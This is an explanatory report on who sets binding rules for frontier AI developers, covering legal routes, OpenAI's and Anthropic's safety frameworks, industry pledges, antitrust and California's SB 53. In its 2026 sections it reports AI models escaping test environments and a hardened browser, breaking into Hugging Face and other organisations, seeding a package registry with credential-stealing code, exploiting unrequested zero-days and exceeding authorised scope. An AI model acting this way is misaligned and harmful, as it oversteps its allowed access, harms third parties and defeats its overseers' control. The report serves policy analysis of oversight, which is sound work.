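# Which bodies set binding rules for frontier AI: courts, agencies, standards bodies or developers

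## What it means for a rule to bind a frontier AI developer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The rules for these companies come from legislatures that pass statutes, agencies that issue regulations and orders, courts that decide lawsuits, technical committees that write standards, and the developers themselves, who publish their own policies. In *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, Gasser calls this polycentric governance, a term he takes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. It means that many institutions make decisions, their responsibilities overlap, and none has final authority.

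A rule binds a developer if breaking it lets someone else impose a consequence the developer cannot refuse, such as a fine or a court order to withdraw a model. A promise the company can drop without penalty is not binding, even if its staff mean it sincerely. Some texts are harder to classify because they bind nobody when published but become binding when another body adopts them.

### Five kinds of body

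Legislatures issue statutes. In the United States these are Acts of Congress and state laws; in the European Union they are the laws that the Parliament and the Council adopt. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is legislation even though it is formally a "Regulation", as *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out. The paper reserves "regulation" for the rules that executive bodies make.

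Agencies are executive bodies that can issue regulations, which apply to a whole class of companies, or orders, which tell one company to do or stop doing something. The US Department of Commerce is an agency in this sense, and so is the European Commission when it enforces the AI Act.

A court's judgment settles a dispute between the parties and may require one of them to pay damages or, by injunction, to act or refrain from acting. It can also become a precedent, which some later courts must follow and others may find persuasive. But a court cannot choose its subjects, because it has to wait until somebody sues or prosecutes.

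Standards bodies write technical standards, which are detailed specifications that companies may adopt or ignore. Some of these bodies are private, like the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and others are officially appointed, like the European standards organisations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the government, but its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary.

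Finally, developers write internal policies. The most important is the safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers also sign contracts, which require another party's agreement.

Schuett and colleagues observe that requirements get more specific down the hierarchy from statute to regulation to standard. A statute might require models to be "safe and secure", while a standard might describe the test for this. Engineers therefore tend to get their most detailed instructions from the bodies with the least power to punish.

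### How one body's text gains force through another

Legislatures and agencies have a good reason to borrow rules written by others. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information about frontier models, while developers are best placed to invent safety practices. They also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, which is a reason not to leave the matter to them. Rules written by people with the relevant expertise can become enforceable through five legal routes.

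The clearest way for a rule to become binding is delegation by statute, in which a legislature empowers an agency to fill in the details of a law. The Office of the Federal Register's *The Rulemaking Process* (2013) says that US agencies get their authority to regulate from Acts of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2014) says that the resulting regulations carry "the force and effect of law". Congress also passes separate statutes that dictate how agencies must make rules.

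An agency that would rather not write the details itself often uses incorporation by reference, which makes a document published by someone else part of a regulation. The document's text does not appear in the official code, but it binds like any other rule. *When Technical Standards Meet Administrative Law* (Bremer, 2022) counts more than 17,000 such references to private standards in US federal regulations as of January 2018. Agencies can also incorporate company documents. When a fault comes to light in a type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration orders owners and operators to inspect or repair it, and the order typically incorporates the manufacturer's copyrighted manual. This is only a partial model for AI, because the manual binds the aircraft's owners and operators, not the company that wrote it.

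When an agency incorporates a standard into a rule by reference, only the edition that the Director of the Federal Register approved has legal effect, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2018). If a standards committee later revises the standard, the revision has no legal effect until the agency amends its rule. The public may also have to pay to read the standards that bind it. In a study of pipeline safety rules that Bremer cites, about two thirds of the incorporated standards were free online, but a complete set cost $9,477.85.

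Through the presumption of conformity, European law gives developers a strong reason to follow harmonised standards without requiring them to. The European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the Act's obligations, as far as the standard covers them. A developer that doesn't follow the standard has to prove compliance some other way.

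Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, developers of models with systemic risk may also rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Neither that code nor the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models bind companies or courts. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes the two together as the most authoritative reading of the Act short of a court ruling. (LawAI is a research institute on AI and law.)

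A text can also matter in court even if it bound no one beforehand. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant met the standard of care, the level of caution the law expected. If the defendant violated a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to an article in Lawfare, a US legal publication. Failure to follow an industry's safety standards counts in a similar way. Plaintiffs may also cite a developer's internal AI policies and aspirational public statements, and present them as a duty the company set for itself and then failed to meet, according to an article in the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. This is a practitioner's forecast of what lawyers will argue, and a judge or jury remains free to give such documents little weight.

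The last route is contract, through which two parties can make almost any text binding between themselves. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of the World Bank, whose detailed policies on environmental assessment and the treatment of indigenous peoples become legally binding once the Bank puts them into a loan agreement. An AI contract can require the developer to run tests for a customer, or it can restrict how the customer uses the model. LawAI describes how Anthropic wrote limits on military use of its Claude models into contracts.

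A hypothetical shows all five at work. Suppose a company writes in its safety framework: "test the model for cyber capability before release". A standards committee copies the sentence into a technical standard. So far nobody outside the company can do anything if the company skips the test. Then:

- A legislature authorises an agency to set safety duties for frontier models, and the agency puts the sentence into a regulation.
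- A different agency, short of staff, cites the 2026 edition of the standard and leaves it at that.
- The European standards bodies adopt the sentence in a harmonised standard, so that running the test earns a presumption of conformity.
- A hospital loses its records to an attack by an untested model and sues, and its lawyers read the company's framework aloud to the jury.
- A bank copies the sentence into its contract to buy access to the model.

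### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues were writing about treaties and international organisations, where people often question whether a rule "really" counts as law. They proposed measuring how legalized an arrangement is on three dimensions. Obligation means that actors are legally bound, so their conduct is open to scrutiny under the rules and procedures of a legal system. Precision means that the rule states unambiguously what it requires, authorises or forbids. Delegation means that third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rule, resolve disputes about it and possibly make further rules.

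Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. A US statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere was binding and quite precise but delegated almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West agreement on security and cooperation, was moderately precise and expressly not binding. Technical standards fall near the Helsinki Final Act in this scheme because they are exact but voluntary and have no judge to enforce them. A developer's safety framework usually starts out in a similar position, though it may be much vaguer.

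Hard law, on this account, scores high on all three dimensions, or at least on obligation and delegation. Soft law covers the many weaker combinations. For AI developers, it mostly consists of guidance, codes and pledges, such as the EU's code of practice, that carry no legal penalty of their own but shape how courts and agencies read legal duties. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) stresses that states, firms and activists often prefer the softer forms, so soft law is not simply failed hard law. Soft law can also harden over time. The international ozone regime began in 1985 with a binding but very general convention, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise and elaborate rules.

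Precision is the easiest dimension to misread, because its effect depends on delegation. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The phrase is vague, but the Act works as hard law because courts have spent decades working out what it means. Without courts, a vague rule means whatever the people subject to it decide it means, which Abbott and colleagues note is the normal condition of imprecise norms in international relations. Similarly, a developer required to make models "safe and secure" could largely decide what that meant if no agency or court ever tested its interpretation. *From Principles to Rules* therefore argues for combining broad principles with close oversight by regulators and third parties. A later paper, *The Concept of International Delegation*, adds that precision can reduce delegation, because drafters who spell out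 more may leave less for others to decide.

### Five questions to put to a rule

Delegation covers several powers, and in frontier AI different bodies often hold them. It helps to ask separately who wrote the rule, who can change it, and who decides whether a developer broke it. A fourth question, about obligation, is what consequences follow from a breach. Precision determines how much room the body that decides on breaches has to interpret the rule.

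In the hypothetical the company wrote the sentence every time. The other answers depend on the route:

| Route | Who can change the sentence | Who decides on a breach | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation by statute | The agency, within the limits of the statute | The agency, subject to the courts | The penalty in the statute |
| Incorporation by reference | The agency, by adopting a new edition | The agency, subject to the courts | The penalty in the statute |
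| Presumption of conformity | The standards bodies, once the EU's Official Journal cites the new version | The Commission, subject to the EU courts | Loss of the presumption; a fine only for breach of the Act itself |
| Evidence in court | The developer, for future conduct | A judge or jury | Damages, if the plaintiff proves the rest of the case |
| Contract | Both parties together | A court or arbitrator | Damages or the end of the contract |

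The power to change a rule can matter more than who wrote it. LawAI has urged California to let its emergency-services office add categories of reportable incident by regulation under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, so that expanding the list would not require the legislature to act.

The fifth question is whether the developer's conduct changed, and no legal text can answer it. *The Concept of Legalization*, by Abbott and colleagues, leaves compliance out of its definition because including it would make it impossible to ask whether legalization increases compliance. A rule is legally valid if a body with the authority to make it did so in the proper way. Whether anyone obeys the rule, and whether obeying it changed what they did, are separate questions. For example, drivers who would have driven at 50 miles per hour anyway obey a valid limit of 55, but the limit has not slowed them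 down. Legal theorists, including H. L. A. Hart and Oliver Wendell Holmes, have disagreed about what counts as law, and *The Concept of Legalization* takes no side.

In frontier AI, a rule's legal validity and developers' obedience to it have already diverged. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the Commission's AI Office. LawAI doubts that the AI Act, read literally, required a report, because the Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to property and seems to mean physical property. The Commission's non-binding guidelines take a wider view and include serious cybersecurity breaches. Yet according to LawAI, OpenAI did not report an episode in May 2026 in which its agents flooded a registry of software packages for the Ruby programming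 language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may explain part of the difference. The July report does not establish whether OpenAI informed the regulator because of the Act, the code of practice it had signed, or concern for its reputation after an attack that was going to become public anyway.

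## Safety frameworks the developers wrote for themselves

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own, the Preparedness Framework, that December. No law required either document. California and EU laws now provide for such documents, but the developers still write the contents.

### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) consists mostly of if-then rules. The company tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It chose them because each could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

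Each area has a High threshold and a Critical one. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

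The process runs as follows:

1. Before release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing, which may involve outside experts.
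3. If the model has crossed one, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that the safeguards work.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision.

A High model needs these safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model.

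Anthropic used to work in a similar way, but it now relies more on written argument. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, and one concerns AI that can automate research. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

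For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. These can differ a lot. For a model that could help a well-funded team develop a novel biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers have security at roughly level four of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as those it already uses for less dangerous models.

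Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its public models and some internal ones. Staff assess how much risk remains after safeguards, and the company explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If its practices later depart from those in the report, Anthropic can return to the reported practices or disclose the change, usually in the next report. Anthropic prefers this to a fixed list of controls, which it came to regard as too rigid. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment.

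### Who can approve, overrule and rewrite

Anthropic gives a member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, day-to-day charge of its policy. It also gives a role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors.

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Approve development or release | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The CEO or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
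| Interpret unclear wording | The Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group, on whether the framework covers a model |
| Overrule a decision | No general power in the policy, but the Board and the Trust must approve some Risk Reports | The Board, whose Safety and Security Committee can review decisions |
| Rewrite the text | The Board, after consulting the Trust, on a proposal from the CEO and the officer | The CEO or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |

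OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has limited independence from the company's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms and can act without it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the company for never stating how much assurance a safeguard has to provide, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Anthropic provides for outside review in a few situations. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. An outside expert must review a Risk Report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The Trust can request a review at other times, and it approves the choice of reviewer. Reviewers can publish criticism but cannot block a release.

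OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their own safety frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets Californian and EU requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider practices, including ones that go beyond the law. Anthropic explains how it complies with California's SB 53 in a separate document. This may leave some of the companies' more ambitious promises outside the texts that regulators enforce.

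### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise, made in the first version of its policy, was to pause training or delay release whenever it could not put in place the safeguards that its models' capabilities required. It grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the pledge but loosened the rules around it. Anthropic extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six and stopped requiring a fixed safety margin between the models it tested and the danger threshold. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help now triggered more testing instead of stronger safeguards.

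At the same time, Anthropic admitted that it had broken some of the old rules. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). The company, which had written the rules itself, judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. One of its remedies for the late evaluation was the longer interval between evaluations.

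Anthropic narrowed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* further with two revisions in 2025. In March, it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, it stopped requiring its current security standard to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Both revisions kept the core pledge that Anthropic would deploy or store a model that had passed a threshold only with the required safeguards in place.

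Version 3.0 removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite drew on more than two years' experience with the policy. Its main argument was that a company that pauses alone may not reduce the overall danger from AI, because that danger depends on every developer. If the others continue, the least careful company would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

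In place of the pledge, the company made commitments that depend on its rivals:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will match it soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
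- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. A model that could help make biological weapons but does not meet this definition would not trigger either duty to delay. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these scenarios applies.

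Critics objected that Anthropic had changed the nature of the promise. One commenter in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum for debating AI risk, argued that the old policy read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have said so if it had always meant to pause only when others made equivalent commitments. In its change log for version 2.0, Anthropic described a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", with no mention of competitors, which supports this reading.

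Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is. The original pledge was meant to limit Anthropic's discretion over whether to pause, before it knew how much it would lose by pausing.

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had added a provision to its own framework that lets it lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release has already made the world more dangerous, so its own safeguards can prevent less of the harm. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival did and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

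OpenAI's approach is stricter on paper than Anthropic's, because its requirements stand until a rival has released something. Anthropic made no unconditional promise, so it needs no exception. But Anthropic requires more internal approval, since both the Board and the Trust must agree when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparing its models' risks with those of other developers' models. No outsider checks either company's claims about its rivals.

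### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their work in 2026, and each presented the steps it took as its own decision. Only some of those steps follow from the wording of the companies' safety frameworks.

OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. The company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, the attack and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

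The Preparedness Framework covers the second reason but barely addresses the first. When evidence suggests that safeguards are failing, the framework directs staff to check the evidence and review the safeguards, but it has no instruction to stop training. OpenAI later linked the two-week pause to the attack and the need to harden its training systems, so the attack probably influenced the decision more than the framework did. OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of the new precautions, added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

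Astra was a more direct test of the framework. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. Read literally, the framework went further and required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls.

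OpenAI could defend this by arguing that it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and that by writing stricter controls it had specified the safeguards the framework called for. But in 2025 OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 18 August it was still rewriting the document. The framework gives no outside body the power to decide which reading is right.

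On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. Astra had broken out of a hardened web browser and taken control of the computer running it. In another test, on recently disclosed flaws in a browser component, it found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection would have to catch the rest.

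In a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI had already restarted its largest training run on 28 August. At release, it planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work. The framework shaped these decisions, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and decided what counted as a pass.

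The September pause looks more like a response to events. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training exploited an error in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. In September, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had needed the time for safety and security work, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Nothing in the 2025 framework obliged it to stop work on all its most capable models after an escape.

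OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, cites the model as an example of holding back a release when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. The decision fits the framework well. If the model was Critical like its predecessor, OpenAI had to show before release that the model would not cause severe harm on its own initiative. But the decision also followed a summer of highly public failures, and OpenAI's explanation does not show how much the framework and the failures each influenced it.

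Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the pauses that the company reported on 31 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, according to Anadolu Agency, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

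Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### How specific the frameworks are

Vague wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave each company a percentage score on every criterion, with supporting passages, reasoning and a suggested improvement.

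Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, which is what a company would have scored if it had matched the best performer on each criterion.

| Area | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
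| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards and checking that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The researchers concluded that the documents work better as internal planning tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

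The researchers acknowledge most of the grades' limits. They checked whether a commitment appeared in the text, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. Scoring involved judgment. The criteria came largely from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study, and a company could reasonably argue that nuclear power is a poor model for software. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0, so it reflects a policy that still included the pledge to pause.

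A company with a low score may still act carefully. OpenAI's pauses in 2026, for example, went beyond its written duties. But the scores suggest that outsiders could not have predicted those pauses from the company's framework and cannot rely on it to repeat them.

### Attempts at joint rules

If competition makes it hard for one company to bind itself, companies could all agree to the same rules. The first broad attempt came at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to publish safety frameworks defining the level of severe risk they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level.

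Many of the frameworks in the grading study followed from the Seoul commitments. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company that broke its commitments. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework is hard to reconcile with the promise about extreme cases, unless a company may base its thresholds on what its competitors are doing.

In a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could see evidence that companies leave out of published reports, but access alone would not let them stop a release.

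On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. It therefore has more political weight than a company's own framework but adds no legal penalty.

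OpenAI has kept asking for common rules. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for shared measurements and incident-reporting procedures. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It favours basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

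That choice shows how hard it would be to apply a common rule. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are difficult to compare between companies and miss some improvements in reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

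Antitrust law is another obstacle in the United States. The Sherman Act's ban on conspiracies in restraint of trade applies to agreements between competitors, including informal ones. Courts usually treat an agreement to fix prices or limit output as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. They judge many other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A promise by rival developers to stop training larger models, or to release them later, could look like a limit on output. Companies that break the Act risk criminal prosecution, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

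A safety motive is a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its rule against competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. AI developers could argue that their case is different because a pause on dangerous models might protect people who never bought the product. But a court might disagree, so relying on that argument would be a serious legal risk.

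Companies can generally develop shared tests, exchange information about security flaws and lobby for legislation together. A company can also pause by itself, because the ban applies only to agreements. Anthropic's commitments about competitors carry less legal risk because it watches what rivals do and then makes its own decision. The risk grows if companies privately exchange plans or make each pause depend on another company's promise.

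White House support doesn't remove the antitrust risk when developers agree with each other to stop at the same threshold. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity without authorisation from Congress. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it currently intends to challenge a planned agreement, but a favourable answer does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. Congress could exempt such agreements, or make them unnecessary by ordering every developer to stop at the same threshold.

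## State laws that require developers to follow their own frameworks

California was the first US state to let its attorney general sue frontier developers for ignoring their own safety frameworks. In 2024 the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after objections from the tech industry, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) recounts. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then introduced the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

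### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 defines two tiers of developer (full text in *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

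Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, but only large developers need a framework. The Act's civil penalty also applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that breaks its duties faces weaker consequences.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. It must cover all ten, but the Act sets no minimum standard for most of them, so a developer that makes only a weak promise on a subject may well comply.

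The framework must address "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model evading the control of its developer or user, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This threshold is much lower than the one for "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

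Large developers also have to disclose several things as they go along:

- With each new model, they publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing, they send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
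- They review the framework at least once a year. If they change it materially, they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- They report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The Act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

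The new whistleblower protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for reporting dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Employees who qualify have strong protection, because once they show that their report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

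Those employees can go to court themselves. Only the attorney general can enforce the rest, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court would have to decide whether a developer that keeps a model on sale for a year in breach of its framework has committed one violation or many. The Act also doesn't provide for an order to withdraw a model. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for this kind of work.

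### A broken promise and an amended one

Suppose a large developer's framework contains this sentence: "We will release no model above our cyber threshold until an outside team has tested its monitoring." On 1 March the company releases such a model without the test. Three weeks later it deletes the sentence, and in May it releases a second untested model.

| Date | What the developer does | Position under SB 53 |
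|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Releases the first model untested | A failure to comply with its framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million |
| 1 March | Claims in its release report that it followed the framework | A further violation, unless the claim was reasonable and in good faith |
| 20 March | Deletes the sentence | Lawful, if it publishes the new text and a justification by 19 April |
| 1 May | Releases the second model untested | Lawful |

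Deleting the sentence doesn't excuse the first release, because nothing in the Act makes amendments retroactive. If the developer had deleted the sentence first, on 28 February, it probably wouldn't have violated the Act on 1 March, and the public might not have learned of the change until 30 March.

The Act doesn't specify when an amendment to a framework takes effect. The attorney general could argue that a published framework binds the company until it publishes another. The company could answer that the law expressly allows it 30 days after a change to publish the new version. A court might have to decide, and its decision would matter a lot to a developer that wants to rely on an amendment immediately.

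### Whether publication is enough of a constraint

The May release illustrates the main objection to SB 53, that a developer can lower its legal duty by rewriting its own framework. Gallagher makes this case for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate AI policies, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Her main example is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published separately for SB 53 just before the law took effect. She describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. So when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy, it was changing a document it did not treat as legally binding.

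A court might not accept this division. The Act defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit, so the attorney general could argue that Anthropic must comply with both documents. Anthropic could answer that the Act requires only one framework and that punishing it for breaking extra promises would discourage companies from making them.

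A developer can avoid its framework's obligations even more easily by wording them vaguely than by amending them. A company that promises only to consider pausing can hardly break that promise, and Stelling and colleagues found that such wording is common. SB 53 makes precise promises legally riskier but does little about vague ones, which gives cautious companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

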